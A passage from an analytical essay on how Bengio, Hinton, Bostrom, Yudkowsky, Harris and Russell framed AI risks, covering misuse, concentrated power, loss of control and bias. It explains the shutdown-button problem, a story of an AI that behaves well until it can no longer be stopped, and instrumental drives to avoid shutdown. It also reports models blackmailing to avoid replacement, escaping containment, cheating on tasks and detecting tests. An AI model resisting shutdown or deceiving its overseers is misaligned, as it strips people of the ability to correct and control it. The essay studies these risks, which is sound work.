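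Bengio thought misalignment was already causing harm. His examples were a chatbot that insults a user and a vision system that is much worse at recognising Black people's faces. On this view, present discrimination and future loss of control can both result from misalignment, but they differ in how easily they can be corrected. A vision system's makers can repair it after release because it does not resist correction. Bengio feared that people might have only a few chances to get a superhuman AI's goals right.

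He named four factors that governments could influence to make a catastrophe less likely:

- Access: who can work with powerful AI systems, under what rules and whose oversight.
- Misalignment: how far a system fails to act as people intend, and whether the authorities ban powerful systems whose developers cannot show convincingly that they are safe.
- Raw intellectual power: what a system is capable of, given its algorithms, computing resources and training data.
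- Scope of actions: how much a system can affect the world, and do harm, despite society's defences.

Three of these reduce the risks of both misuse and loss of control. If fewer people can operate a dangerous model, fewer terrorists and fewer careless operators will have access to it. A less capable system can do less damage, whether someone misuses it or it escapes human control. A biotechnology company that screens its orders could catch a dangerous DNA sequence whether a person or an AI agent had ordered it. To address both risks, Bengio recommended regulation, research and secure laboratories that would prepare defences against "potential rogue AIs or AI-equipped bad actors".

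Misalignment is the exception among the four factors, because a system that reliably does what its operator intends is safer in the hands of a careful laboratory but more useful to a terrorist. None of the factors deals directly with concentrated power, and limiting access can make it worse, as Bengio acknowledged that September. His common set of policies therefore covered only two of the three Montreal groups, misuse and loss of control. He nonetheless argued in an interview with Obsolete that good regulation would help with all kinds of risks.

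### One figure for misuse and misalignment

A month before the testimony, Bengio had combined the two dangers in a formula. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* of June 2023, he invited experts to give a probability to each of four statements, assuming that society made no relevant change to its regulations:

- A: within 10 years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
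- B: if A is true, someone will intentionally instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: if A is true, someone will instruct such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if A happens, followed by B or C, existing defences will protect people from catastrophe.

The risk of catastrophe is then approximately:

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

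Bengio left the values to the experts. As an illustration, if A is 0.5, B is 0.4, C is 0.3 and D is 0.6, the chance that nobody misuses the system is 0.6 and the chance that nobody makes a misaligned one is 0.7. The chance of avoiding both is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the chance of at least one is 0.58. Multiplying that by the 0.5 chance that anyone can build the system and the 0.4 chance that defences fail gives 0.116, or 11.6 per cent.

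If misuse were impossible, PB would be zero and the result would be 0.06. If misalignment were impossible, it would be 0.08. These add up to 0.14 rather than 0.116 because adding them double-counts the cases in which both happen. On these numbers, a government that completely solved one problem would still face more than half of the original risk. The main advantage of having one figure is that someone who fears terrorists and someone who fears rogue AI can see how much each would gain from the other's work, and they have to state which step they disagree about.

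The formula is exact only if B and C are independent once A has happened. They probably aren't, since both would be more common in a world where anybody can run a superhuman system. With these values the error is limited. The result would be 0.08 if misaligned systems appeared only where misuse also occurred, and 0.14 if the two never occurred together. A and D need no such assumption, because Bengio defined the later probabilities as conditional on the earlier events.

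His use of a single value for D can be more misleading. Defences against a criminal with an AI tool may be quite different from defences against an AI that has copied itself across the internet. Suppose that defences succeed 80 per cent of the time against misuse and 40 per cent against misalignment, and that if both happen, each defence has to succeed separately. The total is then about 0.123, very close to the earlier figure. But misuse alone now accounts for 0.04 and misalignment alone for 0.09, so misuse has gone from the larger danger to the smaller. A minister who saw only the total would not know which danger to spend money on.

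The total also combines outcomes of very different severity, because Bengio counted as catastrophic both the death of a large part of humanity and severe damage to human rights and democracy. In *National and International Security in an AGI Context* (2024), he cited a survey of nearly 3,000 machine-learning authors in which between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These percentages likewise do not separate those who expected misuse from those who expected loss of control.

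Bengio remarked in passing that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by almost as much. This is true if everyone with access is equally likely to cause a disaster, independently of everyone else. In his example, the chance that somebody causes one falls from 0.58 to about 0.0009, so the overall probability falls by a factor of about 670. But independence is hard to believe for misalignment, because if no one has learned how to align a superhuman system, the few laboratories still allowed to build one are likely to fail in the same way. Those laboratories would also hold the kind of power that Bengio warned about in Montreal two months later.

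### The groups in the International AI Safety Report

The review that Bengio chairs for governments has another set of three groups, and they were already in its first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). Malicious use is the familiar one. Malfunctions are failures that nobody intends, so the writers put loss of control there, next to ordinary unreliability. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across society and the economy. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

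The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) listed bias among the malfunctions. Its systemic risks were job losses, the gap in AI research between countries, market concentration, environmental damage, loss of privacy and copyright infringement. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to that edition, called its main conclusions "quite comprehensive". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covered only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. A footnote names bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the subjects left out.

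The contents pages allow a comparison of the space that each group received.

| Group | Pages in 2025 | Share | Pages in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 26 | 30% | 26 | 51% |
| Malfunctions | 22 | 25% | 13 | 25% |
| *of which loss of control* | 10 | 11% | 8 | 16% |
| Systemic risks | 39 | 45% | 12 | 24% |

Malicious use filled the same number of pages in both editions, but most other subjects shrank or disappeared, so its share rose to half. Loss of control filled a much smaller share of each edition than of Bengio's own talks.

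Concentrated power received the least coverage. The 2025 edition had five pages on market concentration, which cover only the economic side, and the 2026 edition had no section on concentrated power. This is poor evidence of Bengio's own views, because more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the 2026 edition, over 100 experts contributed, and a disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the chair's views. In his foreword, Bengio attributed the narrower scope to extensive consultation and a wish to complement other work, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. Bengio and colleagues also warned that their categories were not exhaustive and that a risk could belong to several of them.

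### From Montreal to the Security Council

When Bengio spoke or wrote for himself, he kept returning to the Montreal groups. In a blog post introducing his *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, he named misuse by bad actors, concentration of power and existential threats in a single sentence. *Managing AI Risks*, which he wrote with Hinton and other researchers in October 2023, also covers all three. It describes automated warfare, mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance as dangers "especially in the hands of a few powerful actors", and then warns that autonomous AI could make many of these risks worse and create new ones.

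About a year after the FAQ, Bengio explained why he treated concentrated power separately from the control problem. Even if someone discovered how to control a superintelligence, he wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the world would still lack political institutions to stop people from using it against others. He concluded that no single person, company or government should be able to abuse such power.

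In December 2025, Bengio described the groups by who would do the harm. His summary of *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) lists destructive chaos from weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. Under the 2023 labels from the Montreal version, a dictator who used AI to seize a continent could fall under either misuse or concentrated power, since he would surely be making an "intentionally dangerous use" of it. Under the 2025 labels, he is a strong actor, and a terrorist with a home-made virus is a weak one.

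On 23 September 2026 Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. According to the text he published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, power concentration and loss of control of AI. He had used the same groups in the same order in Montreal three years earlier.

| Occasion | The three groups | Place of discrimination |
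|---|---|---|
| Senate testimony, July 2023 | Deliberate harm; unintended harm; loss of control | Unintended harm |
| Montreal panel, August 2023 | Dangerous uses; concentrated power; loss of control | Concentrated power, as a human rights violation |
| Journal of Democracy, September 2023 | Deliberate harm; unintended harm; loss of control | Unintended harm |
| International report, January 2025 | Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks | Malfunctions |
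| Essay summary, December 2025 | Weak actors; strong actors; rogue AIs | Not mentioned |
| International report, February 2026 | Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks | Outside the scope |
| Security Council, September 2026 | Misuse; concentrated power; loss of control | Not mentioned |

Discrimination most likely dropped out because of the word "catastrophic". In Montreal, the panel's question was about the main risks to society, so an answer could include harms of any size. In the essay and at the Security Council, Bengio was sorting catastrophes and global threats, and a biased loan algorithm is neither, even if it rejects many applicants.

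### How Bengio divided his time

Bengio gave the three groups very unequal attention in his talks. In April 2025 he gave a talk to AI safety researchers, which the research organisation FAR.AI published, and he began with the international report. He named its three groups in one sentence, then sorted the examples by time. He described bias, fake content and privacy violations as short-term and well established, and placed AI-assisted terrorism, loss of control and labour problems further ahead.

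The prepared part of that talk is roughly 4,300 words long. About a third of it describes AI agents that plan, deceive and try to preserve themselves, and how people might lose control of them. Slightly less than a third explains a kind of AI that Bengio hopes would prevent this. Together, these two parts are about six times as long as the discussion of concentrated power, which takes up about a tenth of the talk and comes almost entirely near the end. Misuse takes up about a twentieth. The rest covers his personal story, the progress of AI and the benefits of open-weight models.

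The time Bengio spent on each group does not show how he ranked them, however. Experiments on deception take longer to explain than the threat from terrorists, and he was recruiting technical staff for a non-profit that works on his proposed remedy. His strongest language was about politics, near the end of the lecture. If a couple of countries and a few companies had superintelligence and kept it safe for themselves, he said, they might dominate everyone else. He called this "a kind of existential risk for liberal democracies", which stretches the term beyond its usual meaning.

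Two weeks earlier, Bengio had spoken to a general audience at the TED2025 conference, and the balance was much the same. The talk lasts just under 15 minutes, according to the video page for *The catastrophic risks of AI*. The opening part covers his family, his change of mind and the progress of AI, and includes about 60 words on misuse, which take less than half a minute (Bengio, 2025, *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*). They describe the worry of national security agencies that terrorists could use AI to build weapons. He then says that he worries most about AI's growing ability to act as an agent, and describes an experiment in which a model schemed to avoid replacement. He has not mentioned concentrated power by that point.

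At the Security Council, Bengio used six words on misuse, all in the list of threats. He returned several times to concentrated power, complaining that a small group in a handful of countries was making decisions for everybody. But he opened with loss of control, describing AI agents that had escaped containment, cheated on their tasks and launched coordinated cyberattacks. Much of the rest covered remedies that could work against all three threats, such as licences, compulsory liability insurance and a shared system for reporting incidents.

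These incidents probably explain much of the emphasis in 2026. At the launch of the international report in February, Bengio told an interviewer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026)). He meant early signs of models deceiving, cheating and detecting when they were being tested. Bengio and colleagues still judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, which they defined strictly as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

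By 16 September Bengio was telling the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). Five days earlier, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he had written that agents had recently coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. Agents breaking out of a test are alarming, but this does not meet the report's definition of loss of control if people can still shut them down. The incidents are good evidence that control is weakening, which is what "losing control" describes.

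Bengio covered a wider range of topics in July, when he was interviewed at a Geneva summit about the state of AI safety. GZERO Media (2026) summarised the challenges he discussed as reliability, cybersecurity, economic disruption and information integrity. The last two are close to worries that Hinton had listed since 2023, and neither appeared in the speech to the Security Council ten weeks later.

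## How earlier talks presented superintelligence on its own

Years before Hinton and Bengio, other speakers warned the public that AI might take control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a TED talk in 2015, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lectured at Stanford University in May 2016. A month later the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris spoke at a TED conference. All three set the pattern for such warnings by discussing machines that did not exist yet and saying almost nothing about the harm AI was already doing.

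### Bostrom's argument from intelligence to power

According to the transcript in Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom began by comparing Kanzi, an ape who had learned 200 words or symbols, with Edward Witten, a leading physicist. The two have much the same kind of brain, and only 250,000 generations separate them from a common ancestor, which is too few for evolution to have built complicated new machinery. Bostrom inferred that fairly small changes to the brain must account for everything people have achieved, and that a further change, from brains to thinking machines, could have enormous consequences.

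Bostrom then gave physical reasons why machines could far surpass brains. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times. A brain also has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a warehouse. He thought AI might take many years to reach the level of a mouse and then a chimpanzee, but expected it to go from the level of a dull person to that of Witten in moments. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet their fate depends mostly on what people do. Humanity's fate could similarly depend on what a superintelligence does.

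A superintelligence's behaviour would depend on its goals, and Bostrom argued that high intelligence does not guarantee good ones. He defined intelligence as skill at steering the future towards a goal, whatever it is. In his examples, a weak AI that has to make people smile would amuse them, while a superintelligent one could take control of the world and put electrodes in their faces. An AI with a hard mathematical problem might turn the planet into a computer, and it would have a reason to get rid of people because they could interfere. Bostrom called these "cartoon examples" and compared them with the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter.

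Bostrom also argued that people could not count on being able to switch the machine off. Neanderthals had good reasons to switch humanity off but failed because people foresee threats and plan around them, as a superintelligence could. Disconnecting the machine from the internet would not be enough either, since human hackers already get past such barriers by tricking employees. He concluded that the machine has to share human values. He was fairly optimistic that engineers could build one that learns them, but they would have to work out how before they built the superintelligence.

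He mentions jobs only when he defines human-level AI as AI that can do almost any job as well as an adult. He uses missiles and the atomic bomb to illustrate human power. He does not mention bias.

### Yudkowsky's cauldron and the button

Yudkowsky's lecture was more technical. MIRI's abridged transcript, *AI Alignment*, starts with utility functions, which give each possible outcome a score. Yudkowsky argued that any sufficiently capable agent will behave as if it had a utility function. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose would keep paying for rides in a circle, and an advanced agent would not waste its resources like that.

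He then imagined a robot that scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. This goal leaves out everything else people care about, such as whether the workshop floods. It also gives the robot no reason to stop. The robot can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, so adding another bucket of water always raises its expected score a little. The robot might build more robots for the same reason, in case something happens to it.

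The obvious remedy is a button that suspends the robot. Suppose the robot scores 1 for a full cauldron if nobody presses the button, and 1 for suspending itself safely if somebody does. If suspension is the easier way to score, the robot will try to get people to press the button. If filling the cauldron is easier, it will try to stop them. Yudkowsky described an attempt to remove this preference by adding a correction, θ, to the score for suspension:

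- Button not pressed: U = U(normal)
- Button pressed: U = U(suspend) + θ
- θ = best expected U(normal) − best expected U(suspend)

If the best the robot can expect is 0.9 from filling the cauldron and 0.6 from suspending itself, θ is 0.3, which makes both cases worth 0.9. If the robot damages its own shutdown mechanism so that the best it can expect from suspension falls to 0.1, θ rises to 0.8 and the total is still 0.9. The robot loses nothing by disabling the button, and it behaves as if nobody would ever press it. In 2016 Yudkowsky called this an open problem.

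Yudkowsky expected trouble because he believed that an agent can pursue almost any goal with great skill, from making paperclips to making diamonds, and that very different goals call for similar early steps. Travellers to Toronto and Tokyo, for example, both start by taking a car to the airport. Similarly, nearly any goal gives an agent reason to acquire resources, increase its computing power and avoid being shut down. Yudkowsky insisted that these are shared strategies, not new desires.

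Yudkowsky used a story about an AI built to maximise smiles to show why testing might not help. At first the AI makes people happy. A more capable version thinks of giving them heroin, so the programmers forbid drugs, and it turns to altering people's brains. Later it understands that the programmers would change its goal if they knew its plans, so it behaves well until they can no longer stop it. Good behaviour by a weak system is therefore poor evidence that a stronger one will behave well. The story depends on the programmers keeping one crude goal and patching it, which Yudkowsky admitted was not the most likely course of events.

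He does not mention jobs, weapons or bias in this argument. The audience came to hear about open technical problems, so the narrow subject is unsurprising.

### Harris on jobs and war

In *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris wanted his listeners to notice that they found the end of the world entertaining. He described two possible futures. In one, people stop improving intelligent machines, which he thought would take something as bad as a nuclear war. In the other, they carry on, and the machines eventually become smarter than people and begin to improve themselves.

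Harris said that anyone who doubts that outcome has to reject one of three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that human intelligence is far below the highest possible. The speed of progress doesn't matter, because any progress will eventually lead there. These assumptions support the claim that superintelligence will arrive, but not that it will be dangerous. To argue that it will be, Harris pointed out that people don't hate ants, but destroy them without a thought when they want to put up a building. Unlike Yudkowsky, he didn't argue for why a machine's goals would conflict with ours in the first place, and only warned that the slightest divergence could be fatal.

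Unlike Bostrom and Yudkowsky, Harris talked about jobs and war. He asked what would happen if the first superintelligence worked exactly as intended. He thought it would end most physical and intellectual work, and under existing political arrangements he expected unprecedented unemployment and inequality. A few trillionaires might prosper while everyone else was "free to starve". Rival countries would also have reason to panic. A machine that thinks a million times faster than people would do 500,000 years of work in six months, so a six-month lead could be decisive, and even a rumour of success might start a war.

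Harris also discussed social harms, so his talk was not strictly about superintelligence alone. But he attributed all of those harms to superintelligence, so a listener who thought it impossible would have no reason to worry about the unemployment or the war he described. Hinton's warnings about phishing and fake videos don't depend on superintelligence. His warning about jobs partly does, because he appealed to superintelligence when his interviewer doubted that jobs would disappear overall.

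### Why existential risk stood apart

Bostrom had given a reason for concentrating on the worst outcomes in his academic papers. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by scope, meaning how many people they affect, and by intensity, meaning how badly. His examples make a grid of six:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
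| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom's "endurable" risks include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He added that calling a risk endurable did not make it acceptable. Biased parole decisions and corrupted elections would also count as endurable, as a stolen car does, unless their effects were permanent or they destroyed the people affected.

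Eleven years later Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, renamed intensity "severity" and extended scope to future generations. He borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the step from peace to the first war is bigger, but Parfit thought the step from the first war to the second was much bigger, because it also prevents all the generations that could have descended from the survivors.

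Bostrom's case for giving existential risk priority needs five premises:

- Lives usually have positive value, and the value of several lives adds up.
- A life counts equally whenever someone lives it, and whether or not that person exists yet.
- The future could be huge. A billion people living on Earth for another billion years would make about 10^16 lives of normal length.
- The worth of an action is its chance of success multiplied by what it would achieve, even when the chance is tiny.
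- Nothing else people can do now affects the long-run future as much as preventing an existential catastrophe.

If 10^16 lives are at stake, reducing the risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) is worth 100 million lives. On these premises, almost no ordinary good is worth as much. Bostrom proposed a rule he called "maxipok", to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He presented it as a rule of thumb because people have other moral aims too.

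Each premise has a serious objection. Value may level off as lives are added, so that 10^16 lives are not worth 10^16 times as much as one. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), for example, describes a future in which 100 billion people live happily and freely, and rejects trading it for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction.

The usual objection to counting future people equally is that someone who is never born loses nothing. On this view, extinction is terrible for those who die, but the missing generations add nothing to the loss. Bostrom replied that other moral outlooks also condemn extinction, and he quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a shared project to which people owe some loyalty. That is a good reason to prevent extinction, but it doesn't justify the factor of 10^16.

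The size of the future also depends on surviving later dangers. Bostrom reported that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for the total existential risk this century were fairly typical. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent in every century, humanity could expect to last about ten centuries, and with a billion people alive at a time, there would be only about 10^10 lives. The same tiny reduction in risk would then be worth 100 lives instead of 100 million. Bostrom's figure therefore depends on his forecast that the danger would fall sharply once humanity had mature technology and colonies in space.

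Multiplying tiny chances by huge values also makes the result depend entirely on guesses. Nobody can measure whether a research grant lowered the risk by 10^-8, or at all. Bostrom answered a related worry by pointing out that a cave is unsafe to enter if you can't tell whether a lion lives there. This justifies caution about an unknown danger, but it doesn't help us choose between two projects that might each make a tiny difference.

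*Beyond Existential Risk* mainly attacks the last premise, and it shares Bostrom's concern for the far future. It imagines a strong world government that would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction but make the future 5 per cent worse by locking in authoritarian control. If a good future is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Under maxipok, the government is still the right choice, because the rule counts only the risk of catastrophe. The rule would be safe if nearly all possible futures were either close to the best or close to worthless, but the paper finds the arguments for that inadequate. It also recommends work on values, institutions and the distribution of power, including making sure that no single company or country dominates the governance of advanced AI. Bengio's concern about concentrated power therefore has support among people who care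 most about the distant future.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) give a reason to doubt that the worst risks can be studied separately. When a complex system such as a civilisation collapses, its own weaknesses and its exposure to the hazard may contribute most. If so, harms that Bostrom would call endurable, such as a loss of trust in elections, could help cause a terminal one.

Bostrom's grid explains why someone might leave out biased software, but not why the talks focused on AI. In 2002 he ranked sudden causes of extinction roughly by probability and put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and nuclear war second. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, just ahead of a virus made by "a tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic". He also argued that superintelligence was special because it could help people deal with the other dangers, whereas getting nanotechnology first would do little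 to make superintelligence safe. Yudkowsky and Harris did not use the grid in their arguments, so it may have influenced them less than it did Bostrom.

### Two earlier attempts to cover both

About 18 months before Hinton left Google, the computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed jobs and weapons together with the loss of control over AI in the 2021 Reith Lectures, an annual BBC series for the general public. His research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), announced four lectures on jobs, military conflict and human behaviour in *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021). It said Russell would warn of people having "less and less control" over AI as its influence grew.

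The World Socialist Movement's short summary of the series, *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, shows that he gave the subjects separate remedies. Russell explained the danger of giving a machine a badly chosen objective in the opening lecture. In the lecture on warfare, he called for a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, like those against chemical and biological weapons. In the lecture on the economy, he expected general AI to reduce employment in almost every sector and knew of no near-term answer except redistribution. The last lecture returned to control, and Russell proposed that machines should aim only to satisfy human preferences and should remain uncertain what those are. Such a machine would let people switch it off because it might be the problem. This is a different approach to the difficulty that Yudkowsky illustrated with his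 button.

The lecture on weapons was about a present danger as well as a future one. Scott, of De Montfort University, notes in *Reith, Russell, and the Robots* that Russell mentioned the use of a Kargu-2 drone in Libya. He complained that the lecture dealt almost entirely with autonomous weapons, even though armies were more likely to use AI for supplies and for processing information. His complaint is a fair criticism of the title, "The Future Role of AI in Warfare". It also confirms that Russell treated the weapons as a subject in their own right rather than merely as an illustration of superintelligence.

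An open letter of January 2015 had an even wider scope. Printed in AI Magazine as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), it called for research ranging from economics and law to computer security, and an accompanying document set out short-term and long-term questions. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists Russell, Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the early signatories. Two of the three speakers had therefore publicly supported work on nearer problems before they gave their talks. They left those problems out because they had chosen another subject, so the omission is weak evidence that they thought the problems unimportant.

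### What Hinton and Bengio changed

Hinton and Bengio kept the core of the older argument. Hinton's claim that control is a useful sub-goal for almost any task is Yudkowsky's point about shared strategies, and both illustrated it with a trip to the airport. Bengio separated a system's goals from its competence, as Bostrom did when he claimed that intelligence can serve any goal. Bostrom also used chimpanzees to make the same point as Hinton, that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones.

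Even Hinton's later concession that a really smart system would know what people meant had a precedent in Yudkowsky's story about smiles. The AI in that story understood that its programmers would object, but it had a different goal.

Bostrom and Hinton gave different kinds of reasons for expecting machines to overtake people. Bostrom argued mainly from physical limits, which show what is possible but not when it will happen, while Hinton argued from systems he could try out and from the way copies of a digital model share what they learn. The evidence about behaviour changed even more. In 2016 Yudkowsky said that an AI realising its programmers might change its goals was "far beyond what present-day AIs can do". Ten years later Hinton could cite the experiment in which a model used blackmail to avoid replacement. The fake GitHub user that Christiano described also resembles the trickery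 Bostrom had imagined a machine using to escape. These cases make the early steps of the argument much harder to dismiss as science fiction, though they don't prove that a superintelligence would take over.

Hinton and Bengio also had an authority in AI that the earlier speakers lacked, although Russell had some of it as co-author of a leading textbook. The New Yorker's 2015 profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, observed that the people who saw no problem tended to work in AI. Many prominent researchers considered Bostrom's views implausible or a distraction from nearer moral problems. Critics could not easily claim that Hinton or Bengio did not understand neural networks. This expertise is most relevant to what the systems can do. It is less relevant to employment or elections, and Hinton admitted that he knew very little about cybercrime.

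Bostrom's 2002 paper also lists different dangers together, but he chose ones that were equally severe, whatever technology caused them. The paper puts a terrorist's virus near a rogue superintelligence, and elsewhere it includes a small group that uses the first superintelligence to rule the world, which is close to Bengio's worry about concentrated power. Hinton listed dangers from AI regardless of severity, so bias and echo chambers appeared alongside extinction. Russell had already discussed jobs and weapons as well as control, but he gave each an hour-long lecture, whereas Hinton covered six dangers in one conversation at Collision in 2023.

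The earlier talks made little use of the argument that AI risk matters because of the number of people who might one day exist, and that argument later largely disappeared. Harris and Yudkowsky did not rely on it. Bostrom only touched on it at the end of his TED talk, when he imagined people looking back on this century from a million years later. His calculation with 10^16 lives is in his papers. Hinton and Bengio do not base their warnings on this argument, and Bengio speaks of his own children and grandchild.

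Hinton and Bengio have less need of numbers like Bostrom's, because they think the danger may be only years away. About 8 billion people are alive, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million lives, without counting anyone unborn. A listener can accept that figure while rejecting most of Bostrom's premises. But it does not outweigh every other consideration as his does, so a speaker who relies on it still has to compare the danger of takeover with the harm that AI is already doing.

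## Why Hinton ranked bias below other harms, and how ethics researchers answered

On 2 May 2023, as news of Hinton's departure from Google spread, Jake Tapper of CNN asked him in an interview whether he wished he had stood behind earlier critics inside the company, such as Timnit Gebru. Hinton replied that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving, and that the critics' concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over (CNN transcript, 2023).

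Gebru had been one of the leaders of Google's Ethical AI group. In November 2020 the company told her to remove its employees' names from the paper that became *Stochastic Parrots*. She offered to remove hers if Google made its research review more transparent and told her who had criticised the paper, and said she would otherwise consider resigning. Her employment ended a few days later. Google maintains that she resigned and she maintains that it fired her, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition on her behalf, according to MIT Technology Review (2020), but Hinton made no public comment.

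Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, had organised Google employees against a contract to build machine vision for US military drones. She left in 2019 and said she was forced out, though Google said she chose to go. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she called it "stunning" to say that harms felt most by Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers were not existential. She took Hinton to mean that they were not existential to him. She had seen no sign of him when Google punished people for speaking up, and thought that staying silent at such moments tacitly endorsed the punishment. She added that it might be easier to leave before speaking up, but that employees have more power when they refuse work together.

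Margaret Mitchell, another former leader of Google's AI ethics team, made much the same complaints to the Associated Press. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes her as calling it "a privilege" that Hinton could skip over discrimination, hate speech and pornography made of women without their consent. She had used the same word about the pause letter in March. Both women's complaints are compatible with thinking AI is dangerous. *Google's ex-AI chief praised for speaking out* (Thalen) quotes a tweet in which Whittaker said she wasn't disputing that AI poses risks. She was annoyed that women had raised the alarm years earlier and lost their jobs for it.

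Hinton later told Rolling Stone India that he had never dealt with Gebru at Google, and that he kept quiet about her dismissal because colleagues he trusted had conflicting views of it. That is a reason to stay out of a personnel dispute, but it doesn't explain why he said nothing about the subject of her paper. Given his standing, he would have risked far less by speaking than she did. His silence is evidence about his conduct, but it doesn't help settle which harm is worse.

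Hinton used "existential" to mean a threat to humanity, while Whittaker used it to mean a threat to the lives of particular people. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking after a false facial-recognition match, and held her for 11 hours. An arrest like that can do lasting damage to a person without endangering the species. A takeover that killed everyone would be worse, including for the people Whittaker had in mind, but that doesn't settle how to divide effort between a possible disaster and a present one. Hinton partly accepted this. In August 2023 he stood by his ranking but added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Bengio avoided ranking the dangers. The day after the CNN interview, he told the Associated Press that the short-term and long-term dangers were both very serious.

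### Hinton's argument that bias is easier to fix

By June 2023 Hinton had a second reason for worrying less about bias. He thought it was relatively easy to fix. Hall reports that he attributed it both to how people train the models and to who trains them. Hemmadi quotes him as proposing to aim for a system that is "significantly less biased than what it's replacing" rather than a completely unbiased one.

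A year later, when he joined Thompson's Geneva interview remotely, Hinton explained how engineers could reduce bias. If old white men have been deciding whether young Black women get mortgages, he said in Digital Watch's transcript, he would expect the records to be biased, and an AI system trained on them would learn that bias. But engineers can freeze the system's weights so that it stops learning, then test it on as many cases as they like. People, by contrast, behave differently when they notice that someone is examining their biases. Hinton called this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. Once engineers have measured the system's bias, they can reduce it, though he thought they would never remove it completely. He repeated the argument in Stockholm that December, using parole as his example instead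 of mortgages.

In the same interview, he volunteered that he was "an old white male", which might have something to do with his view, since he hadn't experienced much discrimination. Rumman Chowdhury, who formerly led Twitter's ethics team, makes a similar point in Rolling Stone India. She thinks most people who fear extinction are rich, white or male enough to escape structural inequality. Their backgrounds are a good reason to distrust such people's sense of how bad discrimination is, but have no bearing on whether freezing a model's weights makes its bias easier to measure.

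However, it is odd to care less about a harm because it is easy to fix. If a remedy is easy and available, effort spent on it should achieve more, and delay is harder to excuse. Hinton's argument justifies turning to other problems only if someone will actually fix bias. He did not mention bias in the prepared statement on risks that he read to a parliamentary committee in February 2026 (Senate of Canada, 2026), but he called the statement "canned" and it closely followed his Nobel banquet speech.

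### Audits of current language models

Recent audits show how useful it is to be able to test a fixed model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of fourteen language models 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The model answered yes or no to whether an applicant should get a telephone interview. A human manager judging thousands of such pairs would soon notice what the researchers were testing.

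Hinton went too far, though, when he said in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* that nobody can measure discrimination in people. Economists avoid the Volkswagen effect by sending fictitious applications to employers who don't know about the experiment. In the study whose method Gao and colleagues copied, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, and applications with White-sounding names got callbacks 1.6 percentage points more often. Such experiments measure average discrimination across employers well, but they can't rerun one manager's decision with a different name, as an audit of a model can.

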